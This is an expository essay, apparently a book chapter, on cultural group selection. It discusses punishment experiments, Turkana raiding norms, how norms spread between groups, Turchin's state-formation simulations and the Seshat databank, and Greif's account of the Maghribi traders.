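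A norm's benefit to the group matters only when groups compete. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a group in which nobody cooperates and nobody punishes is also stable, so they do not think the model alone explains human cooperation. They add equilibrium selection, which is competition between groups that have each settled on a different self-sustaining norm. This competition should favour norms that benefit the group over those that do not.

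Cultural group selection should also favour groups that lose little when they enforce their norms. In the village of 50, each slip destroys 75 units, because the violator loses 50 and the punishers lose 25 in total. With one slip every two rounds, the average loss is 0.75 units per member per round. A norm whose net benefit is smaller than this leaves the village poorer than it would be without the norm.

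Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter showed in 2008 how differently people use the power to punish. They ran a public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so the group gained 0.6 overall but the contributor lost 0.6. In one version, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend a token to take three from another player.

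In some cities, including Boston and Copenhagen, players punished almost only those who gave less than they did. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they punished generous players about as heavily as stingy ones, partly in revenge for earlier punishment. When players could punish each other, contributions averaged about 18 tokens in Boston and about 6 in Athens. In several of the cities where players often punished the generous, allowing punishment did not raise contributions. Punishing the generous was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging.

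The players were anonymous strangers, whereas people in a real village would know who had punished whom. But the same rules led to nearly full cooperation in one place and mutual harm in another, so something besides the power to punish has to direct punishment at the right people.

### Turkana raiding parties

The Turkana, cattle herders in northern Kenya, have no chiefs or courts with the power to make men fight, yet they raise parties of several hundred warriors to raid other ethnic groups. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in pre-state warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied how they do this. Mathew spent nine and a half months there between 2008 and 2010, recruiting study participants from among nomadic herders who came into a town near the ethnic border.

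In a sample of 88 recent raids, most of the warriors in a party were neither relatives nor people who dealt with one another from day to day. The 118 men interviewed reported at least one desertion in 43% of raids and punishable cowardice in 45%, according to Yirka (2011), in *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation*. The usual punishment was to tie the offender to a tree and beat him, and some offenders had to pay fines.

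Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, puts a warrior's risk of death at about 1% per raid. She told Turkana adults stories in which a warrior sees another man behave like a coward, and varied how the warrior responded. They disapproved far more of a warrior who did nothing than of one who punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved even more of one who punished too harshly or beat an innocent man.

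Her respondents were also more likely to call a punishment wrongful if the punisher acted without consulting others or was outside the group responsible for punishing. For cowardice, this group is the offender's age-mates, men born within a few years of one another who herd and attend gatherings together. Respondents also condemned retaliation against deserved punishment. Rules like these make punishment safer and less burdensome for those who carry it out, and harder to use against generous or innocent people. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) uses the Turkana to discuss arrangements that lie between loose punishment by third parties and a publicly funded police force.

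However, Mathew found no reported case in which anyone had punished a man for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to detect, or that milder consequences are enough because helping to punish a coward is less of a burden than risking death in a raid. The stories therefore provide good evidence that the Turkana disapprove of second-order free riders, but little evidence that penalties keep people punishing.

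Mathew also suggests that informal rules about punishment decay where states take over punishing, which might explain why students in laboratory games so often punish the wrong people. This explanation fits poorly with the results from the 16 cities, where players punished generous people more in countries with weaker courts and police.

The Turkana are not typical either. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, men in most small-scale societies are free to stay at home or drop out of a raid, and successful raiders gain status or goods. A few enthusiasts may do much of the fighting. Among 137 Yanomamö men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so only once, while a small group had each taken part in more than ten. Groups can apparently carry out small surprise raids of this kind without punishing men who stay out of them. The argument that punishment is needed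 is strongest for large battles, where each man can hope that the others will take the risks.

### Whether self-interest is enough

Critics of cultural group selection accept that punishment maintains norms, but deny that people punish, or design good rules, because their groups once competed. Guala (2010) distinguished weak reciprocity, in which people reward and punish only when they benefit from doing so, from strong reciprocity, in which they do so at a net loss. He argued that laboratory games had not shown that strong reciprocity sustains cooperation in ordinary life, where people tend to find less burdensome ways of dealing with cheats, such as gossip and avoidance.

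Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, tested whether people punish to uphold norms or to get better treatment for themselves. In one of two experiments, 119 students played for money against computer scripts that they believed were real people. A student could split 100 points evenly with the partner or pass along all 100, which were then doubled. The partner then returned half of the 200 points or kept 175. A student who got back only 25 could pay 15 points to take 165 from the partner. The two then swapped roles. Students knew beforehand whether the partner had cheated them, or another player, in an earlier game.

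If people punish to defend norms, they should punish a cheat more when he has a record of cheating others. Participants did not do this, either in this experiment or in the other, which had 93 students. The students also did not shun the cheats they had punished. The odds that they would cooperate with a cheat in the second round were 11 to 13 times higher if they had punished him than if they had let him off. This makes sense if punishment is a way of bargaining with someone you intend to keep dealing with.

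The experiments are weaker evidence against the opposing view than Krasnow and colleagues suggest. Students also did not punish a partner more for having a record of cheating them, so they may have been responding only to what had just happened. Fair-minded students may both punish cheats and honour trust, which would link punishment to later cooperation without any bargaining. Only victims could punish, so the experiments could not show whether bystanders punish on behalf of others, which matters most for large groups.

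People who punish for personal advantage may nevertheless sustain cooperation in quite large groups. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, changed three assumptions common in earlier models. Their punishers acted only some of the time, punished violators cooperated afterwards to avoid more punishment, and everyone belonged to several overlapping groups. In their simulations, cooperation then evolved through individual advantage alone. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which people pay into a common fund for punishing. These results weaken the claim that second-order free riding makes competition between groups necessary, though they do not show that cooperation evolved this way in early humans.

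Self-interest might also explain why so many rules benefit the group. Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argued in 2017 that rules reflect the relative power of the parties who try to enforce them. A herder wants his neighbours to punish cattle thieves because he owns cattle. Nearly everyone else in the village owns cattle too, so the village ends up with a useful rule even though each owner only wanted to protect his own herd. Mathew's own explanation of why clans punish adultery also relies on self-interest: clan members have a stake in the marriage because they helped to pay the bride price.

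Even equality may come from group pressure. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* discusses the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thought that people in egalitarian societies are as competitive as anyone else but join together to restrain anyone who tries to dominate.

The fishermen of Alanya also solved enforcement this way. As Elinor Ostrom described in 1990, they listed the fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and then moved along one spot each day, so that everybody got a turn at the best ones. A man who found another boat on his spot had a strong reason to object, because he was defending his own catch. Nobody had to punish for the common good, so there was no second-order free riding to overcome.

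Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann modelled a similar process in 2013. Members of their simulated groups negotiated how much of a common fund to spend on punishing free riders and how much on improvements such as irrigation. People who joined such arrangements did better than loners, and the improvements allowed small groups to grow large. The model still includes some competition between groups, because people move between them and a group that supports more people can send out more migrants.

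Richerson and colleagues reply that everyone accepts that reciprocity and reputation exist, and that the question is whether they are enough to explain large-scale cooperation. Alanya had about a hundred fishermen, who could see within a season whether a rule worked. A country's taxpayers can't easily tell whether a general habit of honesty is making them richer, so they have less evidence to use when negotiating rules. Competition between groups could still favour the habit, because it can work even if nobody understands why one group does better than another.

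The two accounts also make different predictions about whom the rules will benefit. If rules depend on who has the power to enforce them, they should favour the enforcers, and a society of equals should have fair rules whether or not it has rivals. If competition between groups selects the rules, they should benefit the groups that compete, sometimes at the expense of smaller groups inside them. The Turkana fit the second account better on this point. Mathew and Boyd found that Turkana norms of warfare benefit an ethnic group of half a million people at the expense of the smaller groupings within it. A few hundred raiders bargaining for their own advantage would have little reason to favour so many strangers.

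But the men who beat a coward are his age-mates, who will herd and fight beside him again. The beating gives them a more reliable companion, so self-interest may explain why they carry it out, even if it does not explain the scale of the norm they enforce. A better test would be a society that had lived for centuries without rivals. If self-interest sustains norms, most of that society's rules should still be useful to the people able to enforce them. If punishment can sustain any norm, it would have preserved whatever rules the society happened to settle on, including many that helped nobody.

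## How norms pass from successful groups to others

A successful group's norms can spread when it destroys or absorbs its rivals, when outsiders copy it, or when people move in and adopt its ways. Norms usually take centuries to spread by conquest but can spread within years by copying, though outsiders may copy only part of what made the group successful.

### Defeat and absorption

In 1990, Boyd and Richerson modelled how some groups replace others. Each group in their model had settled on one of two norms. Both norms were self-sustaining because anyone who broke the local norm did worse. Groups with the better norm were less likely to collapse, and when a group collapsed, people from elsewhere resettled its land. The better norm could spread even if groups were large, migration was common and "collapse" meant only that the members scattered.

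Settlers can spread a norm to a new place only if the pressure to follow local custom is strong enough to preserve the norm despite migration, and if most of the settlers come from a single group. Suppose a norm sustains itself once 40% of a village follows it. Everyone in one of ten villages follows it, and no one in the other nine does. If all ten villages send the same number of settlers to an empty valley, only 10% of the new village follows the norm at first, and it dies out there. If all the settlers come from the village that has the norm, everyone in the new village follows it from the start and it survives.

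In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) simulated a similar process with 50 groups of 1,000 people. Only one group had the norm at the start. Each year, a group had a 1.5% chance of dying out if nobody followed the norm and no chance if everybody did. The norm spread through the population over 500 simulated years.

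Boyd and colleagues were replying to Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues, whose models showed that learning from others can make cooperation harder to evolve. The two sides made different assumptions about how fast people adjust to local custom. In simulated groups of 100, where people took 2% of their examples from outside the group, F_ST settled at about 0.2 if they adjusted slowly and about 0.8 if they adjusted quickly. With slow adjustment, F_ST fell further as groups grew, but with quick adjustment, group size made almost no difference. Boyd and colleagues argue that quick adjustment is more realistic because new practices often take over a whole population in less than a generation. But an F_ST of 0.8 is far above the median of about 0.07 in the surveys of neighbouring countries. Those surveys cover many opinions that nobody enforces, so strictly enforced norms may differ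 more between groups, but few studies have measured this.

It is easier to check how fast real groups die out. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, reviewed early ethnographers' reports from New Guinea, where small groups had fought one another until colonial governments stopped them. Five studies had enough detail to estimate a rate. They counted a group as extinct once it stopped existing as a social unit, even if most of its members were still alive. Typically, neighbours weakened a group over several years and then defeated it badly, and its members took refuge with relatives and friends elsewhere. Meanwhile, successful groups grew and split.

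| People | Groups | Extinctions | Years covered | Share extinct per 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mae Enga | 14 | 5 | 50 | 17.9% |
| Maring | 13 | 1 | 25 | 7.7% |
| Mendi | 9 | 3 | 50 | 16.7% |
| Fore and Usurufa | 8 to 24 | 1 | 10 | 10.4% to 31.3% |
| Tor | 26 | 4 | 40 | 9.6% |

Soltis and colleagues estimated from these rates that a norm would take 20 to 40 generations, or 500 to 1,000 years, to spread from one group to most of the others in its region.

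A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that 18% of the groups without a norm die out in each generation, that groups with it never do, and that offshoots of the surviving groups replace those that die out. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it grows by a factor of 1/0.82, or about 1.22, per generation. At that rate, the norm takes about 31 generations, or nearly 800 years, to spread from one group in 50 to 45 in 50. But this assumes that the norm alone determines which groups survive. If it only halves the risk of extinction, the same spread takes about 58 generations, or more than 1,400 years.

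Nobody knows how much any norm reduced the risk of extinction in New Guinea. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, acknowledge that the reports contain little about which customs the winners had that the losers lacked. The five extinction rates are based on only 14 extinctions, and two of them on a single extinction each. The New Guinea study shows that groups died out often enough for selection to work over centuries, but it does not show that selection favoured cooperative groups.

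Replacement is also too slow to explain many changes in how people cooperate. Japan moved from a militaristic morality to a more pacifist one within a generation of its defeat in 1945, and the fishermen of Alanya reorganised their fishing in about a decade. A process that takes 500 years might help to explain how societies have grown since farming began, but changes like these need a faster mechanism.

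The models may also overstate a successful group's advantage because they assume that every group competes equally with every other. Akdeniz and van Veelen examine what happens without this assumption in *The cancellation effect at the group level*. Real groups compete mainly with their neighbours. When a cooperative clan grows and splits, its daughter clans often settle nearby and keep the same norms, so one may gain land from another that is just as cooperative. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, this makes it harder, but not impossible, for costly cooperation to evolve.

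### How the Nuer absorbed the Dinka

The Nuer expansion shows more clearly than the New Guinea reports which custom may have mattered. The Nuer and the Dinka are neighbouring cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan. In the nineteenth century the Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory, largely by taking Dinka land. In *The Nuer Conquest* (1985), the anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced this to differences in bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. As Richerson and colleagues summarise his argument, Nuer bridewealth customs held together larger tribes than the Dinka had, so the Nuer could bring more men to a fight.

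Many Dinka survived their defeat by the Nuer and became Nuer themselves. An absorbed family had to live among Nuer in-laws and marry by Nuer rules, so it adopted a whole set of customs at once, including any that had not helped the Nuer win.

Absorbing a defeated group can also destroy the winners' norm. Suppose a norm survives only if at least 40% of a village follows it. If a village of 120 followers takes in 30 refugees who do not share the norm, 80% of the enlarged village still follows it, and the norm recovers. If the village takes in 200, the share falls to 37.5% and the norm collapses. To keep its norm, a victorious group therefore has to absorb the defeated slowly or scatter them among many settlements, as the New Guinea refugees scattered themselves.

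The Nuer case is the best-documented example of its kind, but it is a single comparison between two peoples, and Kelly had to reconstruct the causes afterwards. The custom that spread was a rule about marriage payments, not a sacrifice for the common good. It helped the Nuer by making their tribes bigger. A norm of honesty or fair sharing would spread by conquest only if it too made a group stronger in war.

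### Copying successful neighbours

Norms can spread between groups through selective imitation, without any group being conquered or dying out. In Boyd and Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), people compare themselves with others, including some in nearby groups, and tend to copy those who are doing better.

Boyd and Richerson illustrated the model with norms about drinking. Suppose that everyone in a village benefits when fewer people drink, but that an abstainer among drinkers suffers so much mockery that she does worse than they do. Let x be the share of abstainers in the village. With some convenient numbers put into the payoffs that Boyd and colleagues later used for this kind of norm,

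drinker's payoff = 1 + x

abstainer's payoff = 1 + x + (x − 0.4)

Abstaining gives a villager a higher payoff than drinking only when more than 40% of the village abstains. Each villager gets 1 if everybody drinks and 2.6 if everybody abstains, but a villager who is the only one to abstain gets 0.6.

In each round, a villager meets one other person and adopts that person's habit with probability

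½[1 + 0.5 × (other person's payoff − own payoff)]

A drinker from the drinking village who meets someone from the sober village is 90% likely to stop. An abstainer who meets someone from the drinking village is only 10% likely to start, so the sober village influences the drinking village much more than the reverse.

How far abstaining spreads in the drinking village depends on how often its people meet outsiders. If 1% of their meetings are with people from the sober village, abstainers level off at about 5%, because most converts go back to drinking under pressure at home. If the share is 3%, abstainers pass 40% after about 50 rounds, and from then on local pressure favours abstaining. The village then influences the next one.

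Whether a norm spreads also depends on which groups are in contact. Suppose only one of 50 villages is sober, 3% of each villager's meetings are with outsiders, and those outsiders are equally likely to come from any other village. Only about 0.06% of the other villagers' meetings are then with sober villagers, so the norm stays in the village where it began. In the version where the norm spreads, each group learns mainly from a few neighbours, so one successful neighbour has a substantial influence.

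When imitation works, it can be fast. Boyd and Richerson later estimated that a norm that benefits the group takes about twice as long to spread from one group to the next as a habit that benefits the individual takes to spread within one group. The pace of imitation depends on how often people change their habits, perhaps every few years, whereas replacement happens only when groups collapse. Imitation also lets a village combine a norm against drinking from one neighbour with a better way of settling disputes from another.

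In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, the economist Jason Collins questioned whether this is group selection, asking why the trait would spread in the new group unless it gave individuals an advantage. Above the 40% threshold, abstaining does give them an advantage. Below it, abstainers do worse than their drinking neighbours, and the norm spreads only because people compare themselves with a better-off group. Individual choices drive the process throughout, but a difference between groups determines what people choose. Whether to call this "group selection" is largely a matter of definition.

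A more important condition is that the norm must be self-sustaining in the group that people copy. If a few people in the sober village drank secretly and went unpunished, they would enjoy both their drink and the benefits of the village's sobriety. They would be the best-off people there, and an outsider might well imitate one of them. Similarly, a visitor to an honest town where some merchants cheat without being caught may conclude that cheating is how merchants there get rich. Selective imitation can therefore spread a norm that the group enforces, but it tends to work against one that relies on people making an unrewarded sacrifice.

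### What the Enga bought from their neighbours

The Enga, who include the Mae in the table of extinctions above, live in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. *Historical Vines* (1998), by Polly Wiessner and Akii Tumu, uses the oral traditions of many Enga tribes to reconstruct several centuries of their history before Europeans arrived. Enga clans fought their neighbours, but they also bought religious cults from those who appeared to be prospering. To acquire a bachelors' cult, for example, a clan paid for the sacred plants and spells and learned the teaching that came with them. These cults trained young men in self-discipline and loyalty to the clan. Larger cults brought whole tribes together for ceremonies to which households contributed pigs.

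Buying cults from neighbours spread norms of cooperation between groups without one group having to defeat another. This deliberate copying required influential men to decide that a neighbour's cult was worth having and persuade their clansmen to pay for it, and the sellers had to be willing to teach it. The buyers could easily have been wrong about why their neighbours were thriving, since good gardens or a clever leader could have had the same effect as a good cult. Oral history is also likely to include more about the cults that lasted than about those that failed.

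Outsiders find some practices much harder to copy. A court or a system of shared grazing is largely hidden from them, like the lobstermen's bookkeeping. Its rules depend on one another, and even the people who use it may not be able to explain why it works. It is also hard to try out, because one villager cannot test a court alone the way one farmer can test a new crop in a corner of his field.

Groups that copy others often adopt one practice and leave the rest. Carlos Santana, Raj Patel and colleagues (2016) point to religious syncretism, in which people combine elements of a dominant religion with their own. They argue that cultural group selection may not explain why people adopt one trait and not another. Selective copying is a serious problem for costly moral norms in particular. Someone who admires a prosperous, honest town can copy its roads and style of dress without giving up anything,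 but copying its honesty means giving up the profits of cheating. If the town's prosperity depended on its honesty, people who copy only the roads and dress will not prosper as the town did, and they may take a long time to find out why.

### Moving to a better group

People can also leave a badly run group for a better one. Boyd and Richerson modelled this in 2009, assuming that people tend to move to richer, safer and fairer societies and that newcomers adopt local norms. When the pressure to conform was strong enough to keep the societies different, the norms that attracted migrants always became the most common but never eliminated the others. A village can lose half its people and keep its old norm, as long as those who remain still enforce it. When migration was strong enough to overcome the pressure to conform, the societies' initial sizes also affected the result, so a large society's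 norms could replace a small society's better ones.

Migration can be quick, since a family can move in a season. Migrants don't need to understand why the new place works better, because after they arrive they learn its norms from people who already follow them. Migration is therefore better suited than imitation to passing on complicated institutions, but it works only if the newcomers change their behaviour.

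Mesoudi also simulated migrants who move towards higher payoffs, rather than at random as in the simulation described earlier. One cooperative population sits among populations of free riders, who keep moving into it because payoffs are higher there. If the newcomers do not adjust to local norms, cooperation disappears entirely. It declines fastest at the beginning, when the cooperative population is most prosperous and therefore most attractive to migrants. A group's success can thus destroy the norm that produced it, unless the group teaches its norms to newcomers, makes them comply or limits how many arrive at once.

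Migration may also put pressure on the groups that people leave. Leaders who are losing followers have a reason to adopt the norms that attract them elsewhere, and if they do, the norms spread by imitation as well. But leaders could instead make it harder to leave. Serfdom and closed borders both let a badly run society keep its people without becoming fairer.

### Where the first cooperative group comes from

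Conquest, imitation and migration can spread a norm only after at least one group has it. If a norm needs 40% support to sustain itself, something has to raise support past 40% in the first group while pressure inside the group is still lowering it.

Boyd and colleagues suggest several ways a norm could spread through a group. In a small group, chance alone may be enough, if a few influential people happen to favour the norm. In larger groups, a norm may spread because people copy it along with something else. They imagine a lakeside village where the low-status men form a fishing cooperative. When the weather changes and fish becomes the main source of protein, other villagers start to copy the fishermen's habits of cooperation as well as their fishing. A shock can also change everybody's mind at once, as defeat did in Japan. Boyd and colleagues add that if a few naval battles had gone differently,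 the Japanese might have learned that militarism works.

These events do not need to favour good norms over bad ones, and none of them does. Chance may produce dozens of norms in dozens of groups, and competition then spreads the more successful ones. The explanation is weakest where there are few groups, because a rare accident that would probably happen somewhere among a thousand clans may never happen among five large states.

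Neal raises a deeper objection to Boyd and Richerson's account in *The Evolutionary Origins of Cooperation in the Hominin Lineage* (2022). Their theory is meant to explain how our ancestors in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, overcame the free rider problem. Neal argues that it presupposes cooperative behaviour among those same ancestors, and so cannot explain how human cooperation originated. For example, tribes cannot compete by fighting unless their members already fight side by side, and they can hardly keep their customs distinct unless people already teach and correct one another.

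Richerson and colleagues' account of how genes and culture evolved together offers an answer. They suppose that the earliest groups with norms were only slightly more cooperative than other primates. Even rudimentary norms would have favoured people who were better at learning rules and avoiding punishment, and such people could then sustain more demanding norms. Over many rounds, the scale of cooperation grew. This account avoids the circularity, but only by attributing the first step to kinship and reciprocity. Neal's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that cultural group selection explains how cooperation began, but it is much weaker against the claim that cultural group selection explains how cooperation grew from bands of relatives to tribes and nations.

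### Whether groups inherit anything

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the idea of selection among groups in his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*. He argued that natural selection works on things that copy themselves, and that a gene succeeds by leaving more copies than its rivals. In his view, a successful group usually just gets bigger, richer or more powerful, and doesn't produce many small groups with the same traits. He added that customs don't arise by blind mutation, since people often devise them for a purpose. Pinker concluded that the idea of group selection adds nothing to an ordinary historical account of why some societies prospered.

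This describes empires better than clans. New Guinea clans did split into daughter clans, which presumably took their customs with them. Selection also doesn't require customs to be copied as exactly as genes are. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* that heritable differences are enough if they affect which groups succeed. In the earlier example, 18% of groups without the norm died out in each generation. While the norm is rare, it will spread as long as fewer than 18% of the groups that have it lose it in each generation. A custom could therefore spread even if it failed to be copied a tenth of the time, a failure rate that would be hopeless for a gene.

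In *Too late*, his reply to Pinker, Joseph Henrich argued that models of cultural evolution and group selection had already proved useful. The New Guinea study supports this, because the researchers used the model to decide what to count, and the result could have proved them wrong. An ordinary history of clan warfare would not have produced the estimate of 500 to 1,000 years, which also showed that replacement could explain little about recent change.

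Pinker's point about deliberate design is harder to answer. If people redesign their norms out of self-interest, as Smith argued in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), many groups could arrive at the same good norm without inheriting it or copying it from a successful group. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by how a norm spreads. If groups copy the norm, it should appear first among the neighbours of a successful group, whereas if they design it independently, it should appear wherever people face the same problem.

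In *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025), Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture solves problems faster than genes can, and so increasingly takes over their role. Glasses correct poor sight and caesarean sections save mothers who would once have died in childbirth, which removes much of the pressure for a genetic solution. Societies provide medicine, schools and sanitation, so a person's survival and prosperity depend more and more on which society they live in. If this continues, Waring and Wood suggest, human inheritance may be shifting from individuals and their genes to groups and their cultures, a change like the one that turned single cells into bodies.

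The examples support Waring and Wood's view that people depend heavily on the culture around them, but they are weaker evidence that selection acts among whole societies. Most countries now have glasses and caesarean sections because doctors and patients wanted them, and once such practices spread everywhere, groups no longer differ in them. Societies are also less separate than bodies, because people emigrate and adopt foreign ideas at home, whereas cells rarely move from one body to another. To become units of selection in Waring and Wood's sense, societies would have to stay different in ways that affect their survival, which the speed of modern copying makes harder.

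## What history shows about fair and honest groups in competition

Suppose two ports compete for the same trade, and the one with the more honest merchants grows rich. Honesty may have made it rich, but so may a deeper harbour, or its merchants may have stopped cheating once they could afford to turn down a quick profit. To tell these explanations apart, a historian needs to know how honest or fair each group was towards its own members before one pulled ahead. The historian also has to allow for differences in technology, population and land, because a group with more people and better weapons can win whatever its morals.

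Very little of the historical evidence meets all of these requirements. Studies that track many societies over time measure weapons, farming and the size of states, while those that measure honesty directly cover only the last few decades and provide little evidence about competition.

### Warfare and the growth of states

The most ambitious attempt to test cultural group selection against history is a computer simulation by Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013). In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, they tried to reproduce where large states arose in Africa, Asia and Europe between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They proposed that intense warfare favoured societies with institutions that let very large numbers of people work together, even though upholding those institutions put the smaller units within a society at a disadvantage. Their examples include professional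 civil services, formal education and a willingness to trust people outside one's own ethnic group. An ethnic group that trusts outsiders benefits the whole empire, but another group that helps only its own members can easily exploit it.

The simulation divides the land into squares 100 kilometres across. Each farming square starts as an independent community, which either has or lacks each costly trait. Without war the traits become rare, because a community is much more likely to lose one than to gain one. If g is the yearly chance of gaining a trait and l is the yearly chance of losing it, the share of communities that have it settles at g/(g + l). If g is 1 in 10,000 and l is 19 in 10,000, for example, only 5% of communities would have the trait.

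War works in the other direction. Communities conquer their neighbours and form larger states, and the power of a state with S squares and an average of U traits per square is

power = 1 + βUS

where β sets how much the traits matter. (Defenders get a bonus in the mountains.) An attack by the weaker side always fails. An attack by the stronger side succeeds with a probability equal to the difference between the two powers divided by their sum. Take two states of ten squares each on flat land, and let β be 1. If the attacker averages four traits and the defender two, their powers are 41 and 21, and the attack has a 32% chance. The defender could match the attacker by having twice as much land.

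A conquered square may take on all the conqueror's traits, and this is more likely the more military technology the conqueror has. That technology starts at the edge of the Eurasian steppe and spreads outwards, as chariots and cavalry did.

Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with historical atlas maps showing, for each century, which squares belonged to states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in how often each square belonged to such a state. Its first large states appeared in Mesopotamia, Egypt and North China, as they did in reality. The match became much worse when warfare in the simulation no longer depended on steppe technology.

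| Version of the simulation | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full version | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology does not affect whether the conquered adopt the victors' traits | 16% |

These results are good evidence that the spread of horse warfare played some part in the rise of large states. They are much weaker evidence about costly institutions, because the simulation did not include records of which societies had traits such as a civil service or trust in strangers. Turchin and colleagues assumed that such traits were costly and helped to win wars, and then simulated where the traits would spread.

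All the versions in the table include the costly traits, so comparing them cannot show that the traits were needed. Cavalry might have produced a similar map just by letting rulers move troops faster and hold more distant land. In a separate statistical analysis, Turchin and colleagues found that three variables (distance from the steppe, how long people had farmed there and elevation), none of which measures institutions, accounted for 42% of the variation.

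### What the Seshat databank adds

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested which of 17 possible causes predicted a society's complexity a century later, allowing for the complexity it had already reached. It drew on Seshat, a databank that records more than 100 features of 373 past societies in 35 parts of the world. It measured complexity by a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialised its government was.

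Only farming and war were consistently linked to societies becoming larger and more complex. Societies grew more in both respects where farming was older and more productive, and where military technology was more advanced. The spread of iron weapons and cavalry had the strongest effect. The study measures size on a scale where each extra unit means a tenfold increase. The arrival of both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 units over the next century, which roughly doubles the population, the territory and the size of the largest town.

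The causes that failed included markets, money, irrigation, class divisions, human sacrifice, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and public works such as roads, water supplies and food stores. Explanations that combined farming with factors such as public works and trade fitted the data far worse than those that combined farming with war.

The failure of public works bears most directly on fairness, because a society that builds wells and granaries seems to be looking after its members. But public works are a poor measure of fairness, since a tyrant can build roads and granaries with forced labour and use them to move and feed his army. The study establishes the order of events and allows for many other causes, but it does not measure how fairly or honestly people treated one another. It also defines success as size and complexity, and a large state with many layers of officials may be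 a miserable place to live.

Turchin and colleagues use military technology as a measure of the danger a society faced, since people invest in armour when their neighbours threaten them. On that reading, danger eliminated badly organised societies. But weapons also win battles directly. In one of the study's examples, Kamehameha I united the Hawaiian islands very soon after Western arms became available. His guns are enough to explain this, and nothing suggests that his followers had fairer norms than his rivals' did.

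The Inca, who built the only very large empire in the Americas, are harder to explain. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Inca had llamas, whereas the Aztecs had to move troops and supplies on foot and controlled a small territory. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) that llamas do little to explain such a large and varied empire, and that the 2022 study "papered over" the problem. If he is right, the way the Inca organised labour and storage may have mattered more than their transport. That would fit the theory of costly institutions, but a single empire is not enough to establish it.

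Scholars have also criticised how the Seshat team turned historical evidence into data. The best-known dispute concerns a 2019 article in *Nature*, which reported that large, complex societies appeared before belief in moralising gods. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) recounts how Beheim and colleagues showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the team had recorded the gaps as evidence that such gods were absent. When they used only the observed data, the order reversed. The team retracted the article in 2021.

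In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (2020), historians, archaeologists and data analysts at a separate database of religious history also raised serious concerns about the coding. The Seshat team has since published a corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintains that the main findings did not change significantly. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that warfare had encouraged both complex societies and moralising religions, and that neither had caused the other.

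The 2022 study of complexity avoided this mistake by filling gaps in the data with repeated statistical estimates instead of counting them as absences. Still, iron blades and city walls survive in the ground, while beliefs and everyday honesty leave little trace until somebody writes about them. Poor measurement usually makes a cause look weaker than it is, so a comparison between weapons and morals tends to favour weapons.

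There are also few independent checks. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos identified 127 works in cliodynamics, the field that tests mathematical theories of history against data. Turchin, who named the field, wrote or co-wrote about 35% of them, and about 30% engaged with Seshat.

### The merchants of Cairo and Genoa

In the eleventh century, a network of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods between Egypt, Tunisia and Sicily. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Old Cairo kept discarded papers in a storeroom. A merchant who sent cloth to Sicily had to rely on the honesty of an agent there, who could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

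The economic historian Avner Greif argued, in articles from 1989 onwards, that the Maghribi traders acted together to prevent their agents from cheating. They reported dishonest agents in their letters, and no member of the network would employ an agent who had cheated another member.

Punishing theft together would let Maghribi merchants keep their agents honest for less money. Suppose an agent could steal 100 dinars, and the merchants pay him a yearly premium over what he could earn in any other job. If only his victim dismisses him and another merchant hires him a year later, theft costs him one year's premium, so the premium must be more than 100 dinars to keep him honest. If the whole network shuns him for ten years, he loses ten years' premium, so just over 10 dinars a year is enough. Merchants who punish together can therefore trade in places where the larger premium would make trade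 unaffordable.

Greif contrasted the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who were more individualistic and came to rely on written contracts and courts. In his account, the Maghribis employed one another even when hiring an outsider would have been more profitable, whereas the Genoese could more easily do business with strangers. Genoa became one of the great commercial powers of the Mediterranean, while the Maghribis disappeared from Mediterranean trade during the twelfth century.

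The Maghribis and the Genoese did not compete on equal terms, so the outcome is weak evidence that courts work better than reputation. The Maghribis had no state of their own, and Greif attributed their disappearance to politics in Egypt. Genoa had a navy, and in 1087 the Genoese and Pisans sacked Mahdia, a Tunisian port where Maghribis traded, and won trading privileges there.

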